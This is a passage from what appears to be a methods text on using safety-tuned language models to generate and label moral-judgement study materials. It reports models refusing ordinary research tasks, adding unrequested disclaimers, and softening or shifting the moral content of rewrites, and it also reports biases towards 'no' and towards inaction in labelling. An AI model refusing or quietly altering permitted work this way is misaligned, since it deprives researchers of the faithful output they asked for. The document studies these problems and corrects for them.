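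That study used the models as subjects rather than to generate variations. Opus 5.5 refused a task about an AI's own autonomy in 89% of runs when the prompt described the gamble first, but in only 1% when it described the sure amount first. Changing the order of two options is one of the clearest examples of an allowable change. A model can therefore refuse to write a version because of how the researcher happened to arrange the request.

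*GlobeBench* also shows how much a model's score depends on how researchers count refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. If researchers leave out refusals, the two models score almost the same, 36.8% and 36.6%. If they count refusals as failures, the scores are about 7% and 22%. The similar scores are for different sets of items, since Fable 5 answered only a fifth of the benchmark. Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the coding items and 3% of the games.

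Refusals cause the same problem when a model labels texts. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. It refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign sequences, so its accuracy was measured only on the sequences it screened, most of which were benign.

### Who or what refused

A version can be missing for reasons other than a learned moral view. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues distinguished refusals of tasks a model should not do from refusals of tasks it cannot do. A generator might decline to change the nurse's commission because the story doesn't mention one. This refusal still sets $C$ to 0, but it isn't evidence about safety tuning.

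Some apparent refusals occur because the provider's service blocks a response before the language model can produce any output. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted these blocks separately and found them for six of 200 prompts with Claude Opus 4.6 and none with GPT-5.3. These blocks can be hard to investigate. Mikaelson and colleagues could not find out why Opus 5.5 refused, because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason.

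Variations can also be missing because researchers chose not to request them, rather than because the model refused. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used Google's LaMDA model to test whether programs that detect toxic comments react to the mere mention of a group. They had LaMDA remove references to groups such as Muslims from real comments. They never asked it to add a group to a neutral comment, because they wanted to avoid generating harmful text about marginalised groups.

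The choice was reasonable on safety grounds, but it meant that people had written all the comments that mentioned the chosen group and LaMDA had written all the versions without it. If a detector reacted to LaMDA's style, it would look like a reaction to the group. Fryer and colleagues also rejected rewrites that scored too low on similarity to the original, so comments that needed extensive changes were more likely to drop out. The bias formula applies to these losses too, since $C$ is 0 whether the generator refuses a version or a filter removes it.

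### Partial refusals

Suppose the generator writes the commission version of the nurse's story and adds a note that deceiving patients violates their right to informed consent. If the researcher keeps the note, respondents read a judgement of the nurse before giving their own. The researcher can easily delete a note that is separate from the story, but the generator may also have softened the story itself. Discarding the whole text adds to the missing data. In the invented example, if a further 20% of the severe cases came with such notes and the researcher discarded those cases, the estimate would fall from 0.153 to 0.137.

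Counting texts with disclaimers as refusals can also raise a model's refusal rate. Of the 54 texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Lyu and colleagues, 43 included a disclaimer. Claude completed 3.4% of the requests if those 43 count as completions, and 0.7% if they don't.

Models are poor at recognising partial refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy used a keyword search to mark some responses as refusals, had each model classify the rest, and compared the final labels with those of two people. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for perfect labels, was 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for full compliance. The models often mistook part of a fully compliant answer for a refusal. A count of partial refusals based only on a model's labels may therefore be badly wrong, and people need to read at least a sample of the texts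 that the generator did write.

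## Unrequested moral changes in the text the model does write

A note about informed consent at the end of the nurse's story is easy to delete, but a change within the story is harder to notice. Suppose the researcher asks for the version in which the nurse lies for her commission, and the generator writes that she "gave the patient an optimistic account of his cover". This wording reduces the lie to an exaggeration, but the text is fluent, mentions the commission and contains no warning.

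A *moral shift* is an off-target change in a text's moral content or emphasis. *Softening* is a moral shift that makes conduct look less wrong or less harmful than the instruction asked for. Some moral shifts make conduct look worse instead. If the generator writes that the nurse "betrayed a man who trusted her", the moral emphasis is stronger than the researcher requested, although she does nothing worse than before.

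### How far editing changes moral language

*Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) measured moral shifts when twelve small open-weight models revised, rewrote and continued 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and news texts. Eight of the models were ordinary releases, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and four were versions with their refusal behaviour removed. Human annotators had found moral content in half of the texts and none in the rest.

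A separate program then scored the texts from 0 to 1 on five dimensions taken from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people care about morally: care or harm, fairness or cheating, loyalty or betrayal, authority or subversion, and purity or degradation. If $h_i$ is the score of the human original on dimension $i$ and $m_i$ the score of the model's version, the change in strength is

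$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\phi(m_i)-\phi(h_i)\right], \qquad \phi(x)=x+\frac{0.5}{1+e^{-10(x-0.5)}}.$$

Greco and colleagues treat a dimension as present in the text when it is above 0.5, and the function $\phi$ gives extra weight to changes that cross that level. If a rewrite raises only one dimension, strength rises by 0.086 when that dimension goes from 0.4 to 0.6, but by 0.050 when it goes from 0.1 to 0.3. The largest possible change is about 1.5 in either direction.

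Their other measure ranks the five dimensions before and after the edit. Five dimensions form ten pairs, and the change in order is the share of those pairs whose ranking reverses. The twelve models had these average values:

| Task | Change in strength | Change in order |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |

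Revising and rewriting therefore left the average strength of moral language almost unchanged, but reversed the order of roughly 1 to 2.5 of the ten pairs. A story's moral emphasis can shift even when the average stays the same. Suppose the nurse's story scores 0.7 on fairness, 0.5 on care and close to zero on everything else, and a rewrite swaps the first two scores. The change in strength is zero and the change in order is 0.1, but the story has gone from being mainly about cheating a man over a bill to being mainly about looking after him.

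The order measure can also exaggerate changes, because two dimensions that both score near zero may swap places after a trivial rewording, and this counts as much as a swap between the two strongest. Greco and colleagues did not have human editors revise the same texts, so their figures don't show how much reordering a careful person would have caused.

When the models continued a text, they all made its moral language stronger. They also tended to add moral language, mostly about authority and loyalty, to texts that had none. This is a concern for researchers who ask for a new motive, because the generator has to invent material as well as rephrase the story.

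### Asking for more or less moral emphasis

Greco and colleagues also asked the models to emphasise any moral dimension they detected in a text and to return the text unchanged if they detected none. The models often added moral language to neutral texts anyway. In a small check on two of the five datasets, GPT-4o, a larger model, left neutral texts neutral, so this failure may be less common outside small open models.

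In another condition, the prompt named a moral dimension and asked the model to make it less prominent. When revising, ten of the twelve models reduced average strength across all five dimensions, by up to 0.21, but EuroLLM and Aya increased it by about 0.06. These two models may have weakened the named dimension while strengthening others. Even so, a researcher who asks for a flatter moral tone may get a text with more moral language.

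The models refused about 6% of requests for plain edits, 10% of requests to emphasise whatever moral content they found, and 3% of requests to strengthen or weaken a named dimension. About 55% of the refusals were for texts without moral content, which made up half of the set, so moral content hardly affected which texts the models refused.

### Stronger moral language and worse conduct

Moral language can increase without anyone in the text behaving worse. For example, a closing sentence about every patient's right to the truth adds moral language without changing what the nurse does. Raising her commission from 50 dollars to 5,000, on the other hand, makes her conduct look worse without adding a moral word.

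Greco and colleagues' scores also combine a virtue and a vice in each dimension. A sentence about the nurse harming the patient and one about her caring for him can both score high on the care/harm dimension. If the generator replaces the first with the second, the score may hardly change, although the story now presents her as kind. The scores can therefore reveal some moral shifts but can't identify softening.

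The scoring program is another source of uncertainty. Its labels exactly matched the human ones for only 13% of the 80,700 texts in which annotators had found moral content. Greco and colleagues used only texts on which the program and the annotators agreed, which makes the scores of the original texts more trustworthy, but they report no human check of the scores given to the models' versions.

### Edits that move opinions

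The wording of a text can also change the position it takes. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to write with as much or as little help from GPT-4o-mini as they liked, and 45 to write without it. Twenty-seven of the 55 used the model extensively to generate text. By GPT-4o's classification, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher in this group than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

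Participants chose how heavily to rely on the model, so random assignment does not rule out other causes of this difference. People without a firm opinion may have relied on it more and would have written neutral essays anyway. If the model did cause the difference, this is another kind of moral shift. A generator that removes a narrator's opinion to balance a story may also remove something that respondents would have used to judge the case.

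Students and models revised the same 86 essays, so the comparison avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues report that all three models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. When asked for a general revision, the models used 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, while the students' changes were typically under 5%. An increase in both makes the text more emotional, but not necessarily kinder.

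Much of the movement depended on what else was in the prompt. To compare meanings, the researchers used a program that represents each essay as a list of numbers, so that essays with similar content lie close together. They then measured the shift between the draft and the revision under an instruction to revise for grammar:

| Model | Without the expert's comments | With the expert's comments |
|---|---|---|
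| GPT-5-mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |

The main comparisons all included comments on claims and evidence as well as surface errors, so the models had a reason to change more than the grammar. Claude Haiku had probably received such comments when it reversed a student's conclusion about the cars. The reversal is still a serious error, because no comment about evidence justifies reversing a claim. But the smaller shifts are better evidence of what a grammar instruction does by itself.

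The instruction for "minimal edits" was also less strict than its name suggests. It read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," so the large increase in adjectives under it is evidence about ordinary rewriting, not evidence that the models ignored a request for restraint.

### Selfish and deceitful characters

None of those essays required a model to present bad conduct convincingly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The models received a description of the character and scene and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. A language model then listed every departure from the character's traits and graded each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe).

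If $D$ is the sum of these grades, $D_m$ the highest single grade and $T$ the number of turns the character speaks, the score for fidelity is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T.$$

Averaged over all the models, fidelity fell at each step down the moral scale:

| Character | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Scores fell most, by 0.43 points, between flawed characters and egoists. Villains, who set out to harm others, scored only slightly lower than egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone ill. The pattern was the same in first-person and third-person prompts, and letting the models reason before answering did not help.

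The effect is consistent but moderate. Each inconsistency of the mildest grade lowers a character's score by half a point, so the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains equals roughly one more minor inconsistency per character. The bonus for each turn complicates the comparison slightly, because speaking less would by itself lower bad characters' scores.

Some of the lapses made the characters more hostile. In one scene, two rulers were supposed to try to outwit each other through charm and hidden motives, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. GLM-4.6 wrote a quieter contest closer to the description. Replacing deceit with open aggression doesn't soften the scene, but it is still a moral shift, because a reader may well judge the two differently.

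### Warmer and more formal emails

In workplace writing, the models' edits had a more uniform tone. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players write emails as a human resources officer, for instance to refuse a new employee a private office. They collected more than 600 emails by people and models. Gemini 3 Flash rated the emails for empathy and formality, and its ratings agreed well with human annotators' ratings.

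The human emails ranged from warm to curt and from casual to formal. When models rewrote them, the results moved towards high empathy and high formality, and the emails furthest from that combination changed most. The researchers had partly asked for this, since the rewrites were meant to improve the emails and the task for the private office called for "a warm, professional email". The convergence therefore shows what models treat as an improvement in an office email, but does not establish that they would add warmth when told to change nothing else.

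If the same tendency carries over to stories, it could change respondents' moral judgements without changing any event. A nurse who says "Don't worry, you're covered" and one who says "I understand how worrying this must be, and I'm pleased to confirm that your insurance will cover the full cost" tell the same lie. Some respondents will find the second nurse more considerate and others more calculating.

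### Safety tuning, polish or lack of skill

Safety tuning could explain many of these shifts, but so could a general habit of polishing, which models may acquire from training that rewards text people like. The models may also lack the skill to write a convincing liar or a curt email. If safety tuning is the cause, the shifts should appear mostly in stories about doubtful conduct, while a habit of polishing should affect harmless texts too. If the models lack skill, they should make errors in any intricate task, and good examples or a more capable model should reduce those errors.

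The essays about self-driving cars fit the polishing explanation best. There is little reason for safety tuning to make a model favour such cars, yet models from three developers shifted the essays in the same direction. But Abdulhai and colleagues had no untuned versions to compare, so they cannot rule out that safety tuning contributed.

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weak portrayals of villains to safety tuning. They point out that hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains drew some of the highest penalties, averaging 3.52 to 3.55. But loyal villains drew a higher average penalty, 3.74, and developers have no reason to train models to avoid loyalty. Loyal paragons drew almost the same penalty (3.43) as manipulative egoists (3.42). There were only 23 loyal villains and 26 deceitful ones, so the exact ranking means little, but the penalties don't clearly follow what safety tuning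 discourages.

The ranking of models is also ambiguous. Yi and colleagues note that Claude models, which they describe as known for strong safety tuning, played villains worse than their general ability would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 entries, ahead of only DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which they do not single out for strong safety tuning.

It is also unclear why safety tuning would make a model write a schemer as a bully. Yi and colleagues suggest that the tuning penalises deceptive language more than aggression. It is equally possible that scheming is hard to write, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows, wants and hides. A comparison with untuned models, or with human writers given the same descriptions, could help decide between these explanations, but the study includes neither.

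Greco and colleagues' models without refusal behaviour offer a more direct comparison, though only two of the four have a matching ordinary release in the study. The figures below are changes in the order of the moral dimensions:

| Model | Revise | Rewrite | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without refusals | 0.152 | 0.245 | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.289 |
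| Qwen2.5 7B, without refusals | 0.082 | 0.123 | 0.277 |

Without its refusal behaviour, Llama reordered the dimensions more and Qwen less. When continuing texts, Qwen also added much less moral language (0.223 instead of 0.388), while Llama's figure hardly changed. If the mechanism behind refusals also caused moral shifts, both models should have changed in the same direction. Other effects of safety tuning could still cause these shifts, because a model that can no longer refuse may keep everything else it learned about acceptable wording.

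In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a safety instruction on Mistral Instruct v0.1, a model whose developer reported no safety tuning. The model wrote replies to 227 hateful messages, with the instruction at the start of the prompt for some replies and absent for others. The instruction was to assist with care and respect, avoid harmful or negative content, and promote fairness and positivity. Because the same model wrote both sets of replies, differences in skill or learned habits of polish cannot explain why one set might differ from the other.

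Readers rated the amount and logic of the supporting arguments on a five-point scale. Replies written with the safety instruction averaged 3.04, and those written without it averaged 3.38. The two sets scored almost the same for politeness and suitability. The replies with the instruction more often denounced the hateful message instead of answering its argument. They also contained more phrases such as "it is important to", although 41% of those phrases came from the replies without the instruction.

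This is good evidence that a safety instruction can change the substance of a text as well as its tone. But the evidence comes from one small, old model, and Bonaldi and colleagues did not test an equally long harmless instruction, which might also have distracted the model. Most importantly, they varied a prompt, whereas safety tuning changes the network, so its effects on a rewritten story could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

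Nguyen and colleagues' work helps to distinguish the effect of a model's default style from a lack of ability. They asked Qwen3 30B to rewrite emails so that they scored 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed with only the instruction, but came closer when the prompt included cold, casual emails written by people. Examples in a prompt do not retrain a model, so it must already have had some of the ability to write this way, but its default style had interfered.

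The model probably still lacked some skill. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The perplexity of cold, casual emails written by people fell from 39.0 to 10.8 when the model had examples, but that of the model's own attempts was only 2.4. The model's cold emails were still quite different from the ones people write. The experiment can't show whether safety tuning or other training produced the default style, since either could discourage rudeness.

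### What would settle the cause

None of these researchers compared the same model before and after safety tuning on both doubtful and harmless stories. Someone who did could subtract the general habits. Suppose the generator has to change the nurse's motive to her commission, and in a control story it has to change her reason for moving an appointment. The outcome is the share of versions that contain an unrequested sentence about her feelings. The figures are invented:

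| Requested change | Before safety tuning | After safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
| She lies for her commission | 10% | 34% |
| She moves an appointment because a scanner is broken | 6% | 12% |

Tuning raised the share by 24 points in the commission story and by 6 points in the control story. The difference, 18 points, is the part that depends on the doubtful conduct:

$$(34-10)-(12-6)=18.$$

This calculation assumes that polishing would have increased equally in both stories. The control story must also be about as difficult to rewrite, or the 18 points will include any difference in how well the model rewrites the two stories. A researcher could add an intricate but harmless case, such as a nurse who has to keep a colleague's surprise party secret from several people.

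The best way to isolate the effect of safety tuning is to compare the model with a version that has learned to follow instructions but has not yet been safety-tuned. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to follow instructions at all, so its rewrites would differ for many other reasons. The intermediate version is difficult to obtain because developers often do both kinds of training together, and those who sell access to closed models rarely release earlier versions. For most generators in current use, a researcher can show that a moral shift occurs but can only guess how much of it comes from safety tuning.

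### The nurse's commission

For the estimate, the cause matters less than the kind of shift. Softening in the commission version will usually make the effect of the motive look too small, while added condemnation may make it look too large. The studies suggest several forms that a shift could take in this story:

| What the generator writes | Moral language | Conduct compared with the request |
|---|---|---|
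| "She lied because she would earn a commission." | Plain | As requested |
| "Behind on her rent, she lied because she would earn a commission." | Plain | Softer, because she has an excuse |
| "She gave him an optimistic account of his cover because she would earn a commission." | Weaker | Softer, because the lie is now an exaggeration |
| "She betrayed his trust and lied because she would earn a commission." | Stronger | The same |
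| "She told him to sign before she lost patience, because she would earn a commission." | Plain | Different, because she puts pressure on him and no longer lies |

None of the researchers tested this exact rewrite, so it is unknown how often each version would occur. Yi and colleagues' results give the most specific reason for concern, because the request turns a well-meaning liar into a selfish one, and they found that fidelity fell most between flawed but good characters and egoists. But their models were playing parts in dialogue, while a generator only has to state a motive in one plain sentence, which may be much easier.

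The rewrite is also more vulnerable to unrequested moral changes than a paraphrase would be. To introduce a commission, the generator has to fill in who pays it, how much it is and whether the nurse needs the money. If the instruction doesn't specify these details, the generator can add an excuse, such as unpaid rent, as ordinary background. A researcher can reduce this risk by supplying the details, and some developers train editing models to make smaller changes.

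A score for moral language would miss the unpaid rent, because the sentence has no more moral vocabulary than the requested version. It would probably flag "betrayed his trust", even though that phrase doesn't change what the nurse did. To catch both, a checker needs to examine what the nurse did, what she knew and why she did it, and separately how the narrator describes her.

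## Labels from an aligned model and their correction with human judgements

Suppose respondents explain in their own words what they think of the nurse, and a safety-tuned model labels each explanation as blaming her or not. If the model labels answers that merely mention her commission as blaming her, the labels will overstate how much blame respondents expressed, even if the generator wrote the stories faithfully.

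### Equal and unequal errors

Let $H$ be the share of answers that a careful human reader would label as blame, and $L$ the share that the model labels as blame. With 0 for the original version and 1 for the perturbed one, the measured effect is

$$L_1 - L_0 = (H_1 - H_0) + (e_1 - e_0), \qquad e = L - H.$$

If the labeller overstates blame by 10 points in both versions, the errors cancel and the estimated effect of the motive is correct. If it overstates blame by 5 points in the health version and 15 in the commission version, the difference adds 10 points to the estimated effect.

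Errors often affect a fraction of the answers instead of adding a fixed number of points. Say the labeller marks a fraction $f$ of the non-blaming answers as blame and misses a fraction $g$ of the blaming ones. If both fractions are the same in the two versions, then

$$L_1 - L_0 = (1 - f - g)(H_1 - H_0).$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $g = 0$, true shares of 40% and 70% become 52% and 76%, and the effect shrinks from 30 points to 24. Equal error rates can therefore shrink a real effect, but they can't produce an effect where there is none.

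A labeller can create a false effect if its error rate differs between versions of a prompt, even when its overall accuracy is high. Suppose 40% of answers blame the nurse in both versions, so her motive makes no difference. A labeller that wrongly marks 5% of the non-blaming answers as blaming her in the health version, and 20% in the commission version, will produce rates of 43% and 52%. The 9-point difference comes entirely from the labeller, even though it agrees with the human reader on 92.5% of all answers.

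### Leanings towards "no" and towards inaction

Unequal errors are likely when the labeller has a view about the very feature that the researcher changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases that could have this effect. In their first study, four models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Where the benefits of an act conflicted with a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did (*omission bias*). In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while people showed no such tendency.

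Both results also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the average gap between "yes" and "no" on opposite wordings as 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1).

Cheung and colleagues studied models as respondents, but a labeller deciding whether conduct was wrong does much the same task. Changing the nurse's lie to silence replaces an act with an omission. If the labeller is more lenient towards omissions than the population being studied, its labels will overstate the effect of this change. A bias towards answering "no" makes the nurse look better if the question is "Did she act wrongly?" and worse if it is "Was her conduct acceptable?".

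In their fourth study, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these leanings. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that was only pretrained, one tuned as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the other two did not.

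This kind of before-and-after comparison is missing for rewriting. Centaur also had further training, so further training alone doesn't explain the biases. The content of the chatbot training is a more likely cause, but that training teaches tone, helpfulness and conversational format as well as safety, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A model with only pretraining may also answer closer to chance, which would make any bias harder to detect.

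*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down. In the first scenario, the friend is waiting to be told, and the question is whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver should stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die in the second.

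Across thirteen models, the rate of this double "no" ranged from 6% of pairs (GPT-4o) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. These rates are probably too high for ordinary cases, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher disagreed with itself. Among the eight models in their main analysis, the average was 30% on these scenarios and about 17% on randomly selected ones. The test also can't separate Cheung and colleagues' two biases, because "no" means inaction in both halves of every pair. A model with no preference for inaction but a strong leaning towards the word "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction.

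Asking the eight models to reason step by step reduced the double "no" from 30% to 14% on average, but the double "yes", which is just as inconsistent, rose from 6% to 14%. Total inconsistency therefore fell only from 36% to 28%, so counting only the double "no" would greatly overstate how much the prompt helped.

The labels may also depend on who is in the story. Across 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan found that nine models' choices in ethical dilemmas depended on protected attributes of the people involved, and that open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. If two versions of a story differ only in the patient's ethnicity, a labeller with such a preference could report an effect that the respondents did not show.

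### How one leaning affects two versions unequally

A labeller's leaning towards "no" may not cancel out, even if it gets the same question about both versions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) covers 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty dilemmas. The form of the question mattered most when a model was almost undecided, and hardly at all when it was firmly on one side.

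Huang describes this pattern with a formula. If $\theta$ is the model's own position on a scale from −1 to 1, $m$ the strength of the pull from the question's form and $s$ a measure of how gradually the answer changes with $\theta$, the probability of a given verdict is

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The sign depends on which verdict the pull favours. To apply this to the nurse, let the verdict be "wrong" and let positive values of $\theta$ mean that the labeller thinks she acted wrongly. Imagine that it is undecided about the lie for the patient's health ($\theta = 0$) and fairly sure about the lie for a commission ($\theta = 0.6$). With $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, it would call her conduct wrong at these rates:

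| Question | Health | Commission | Effect of the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull from the question | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| "Did she act wrongly?" | 38% | 92% | 54 points |
| "Was her conduct acceptable?" | 62% | 97% | 35 points |

The bias towards "no" is the same throughout, yet the measured effect of the motive differs by 19 points between the two questions. The errors don't cancel because the commission version is clear enough that the bias doesn't change its labels, but the health version is not. Averaging the two questions gives 44.5 points, which is almost the right answer. Asking opposite questions is easy and needs no human labels, but it only removes errors caused by the form of the question. A labeller that judges people who take commissions too harshly will do so with both wordings.

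Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral letters is less dependable. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models and found that switching English questions from A/B to yes/no raised the number of answers meaning "no" by 31 to 203%. Letters seem preferable on that evidence, but Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that responses also changed when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

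Asking a model to answer with letters instead of "yes" or "no" can reduce its bias, but it makes some newer models more biased. Huang measured bias on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the yes/no test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a bias of 0.70 towards "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. With letters, it had almost no preference between affirming and denying. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting passed the yes/no test with a combined bias of only 0.08, but with letters it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

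### Reading an answer and judging conduct

Many labelling tasks only require the labeller to record what somebody else decided, not to make a moral judgement. Huang had models state their decisions in free text, then had labellers from two model families record each decision. The two labellers agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and they never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 cases where both found one. All 159 disagreements were about whether the response made a decision at all. The same uncertainty arises with the respondent who can see why the nurse lied but would not have done it himself. Human respondents may hedge more than Huang's models did, so agreement on survey answers would probably be lower than 99.3%.

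Agreement drops when the label depends on a moral or stylistic judgement. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three models labelled translations and summaries of court material. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers. They could not label sanitised content consistently, so the researchers dropped that measure. Kappa measures only whether the models agree, so even at 0.98 they could share the same errors if developers trained all three to see the same things as objectionable.

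Stefan Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) directly compares model labellers with people. Its human data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, acting as judges, rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than the users did, but there was no such gap for refusals that cited technical limits. A general bias towards cautious answers would have affected both kinds, so the models seem to rate refusals higher specifically for the moral reason.

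The users aren't necessarily right, since someone who has just been refused has a stake in the verdict, and a bystander might side with the models more often. But a study of what users prefer needs the users' own verdict, and a model judge would overstate how much they like refusals made on principle. This error would mostly favor one of the two answers being compared, because the other usually contains no refusal.

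### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers often check a labeller against people before relying on it. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the researchers compared GPT-5.5's labels for types of refusal with human labels on 100 examples, found moderate to high agreement, and then had it label 3,200 responses. A check like this measures the error but leaves it in the results. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to remove it:

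1. The model labels all $N$ cases, and the researcher takes the mean.
2. People label a random sample of $n$ cases without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each sampled case, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human one, and averages these differences.
4. The researcher adds that average to the mean from the first step.

$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (H_j - L_j)$$

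For example, a model might label the conduct "wrong" in 70% of 10,000 cases. In a random sample of 400 of those cases, the model gives that label to 72% and people give it to 60%. The human rate is 12 points lower, so the corrected figure is $70 - 12 = 58\%$.

The estimate is 58% rather than the 60% that people gave because the method adjusts for a chance difference between the sample and the full set. The model labels 72% of the sample as wrong, compared with 70% of the full set. The method treats this as a sign that the sample slightly overstates the share of wrong cases, so it lowers the human figure by 2 points.

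The correction works whatever causes the model's errors, such as safety tuning, a bad prompt or missed sarcasm. The average difference between the model's labels and human labels in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across all the cases. The correction also works if the model refuses to label some cases. The researcher can give each refused case a placeholder such as 0.5, and the correction will remove the resulting error, provided that people can still sample and label those cases.

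A better labeller makes the estimate more precise. The squared standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-L)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{N}.$$

If people and the model disagree on 18% of the sample, $H - L$ is 1 or −1 in those cases and 0 in the rest. Its variance is $0.18 - 0.12^2 = 0.1656$, and dividing by 400 gives 0.000414. The second term is $0.7 \times 0.3 / 10{,}000 = 0.000021$. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two terms, about 0.021. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/400} \approx 0.0245$.

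So adding 10,000 model labels makes 400 human labels about as informative as 550. This gain is useful, but far smaller than the number of model labels might suggest. If the model and human labels disagreed on more than about 25% of the sample, with the same 12-point gap, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos and other colleagues soon removed this risk by multiplying the model's labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method, while 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones, and researchers can estimate it from the sample. In the example it is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 58.7% with a standard error of 0.019.

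### One correction for each version

A researcher who wants the effect of the nurse's motive has to correct each version with its own human sample. In this invented example, the 70% from before is for the health version, and the commission version also has 10,000 cases and a sample of 400:

| | Health | Commission | Effect of the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all cases | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
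| Model, sample | 72% | 84% | |
| People, sample | 60% | 80% | |
| Corrected separately | 58% | 81% | 23 points |
| Corrected by the average error | 62% | 77% | 15 points |

The model overstates wrongness by 12 points in the health version but only 4 in the commission version. Subtracting the average of 8 from both leaves the health figure 4 points too high and the commission figure 4 points too low, so the estimated effect is still off by 8 points. If the researcher collected human labels only for the original stories and applied the 12-point correction to both versions, the estimated effect would again be 15 points.

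Separate samples require twice as many human labels, and the difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate. If people and the model disagree on 10% of the commission sample, the standard error of the 23-point difference is about 2.6, and the 95% interval runs from 18 to 28. That interval excludes the model's 15-point difference, but detecting an effect of 3 points would require many more human labels.

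The correction also has to be recalculated for every labeller. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) gave people and two versions of GPT-3.5 scenarios in which someone causes harm either personally, by pushing a man off a bridge, or at a distance, by diverting a runaway boxcar. The standardised difference between responses to the two kinds of scenario was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for one model version and 12.11 for its successor. Repeated runs of one model vary less than thirty people do, which inflates the models' figures, but this alone probably does not explain the increase between versions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which tested 52 models on whom a self-driving car should spare, likewise reports that updates did not reliably bring models closer to human judgements.

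The human labels, which are the expensive part, are still valid after a model update, so the researcher only has to run the new model on all the cases and recalculate the differences.

### Design-based supervised learning

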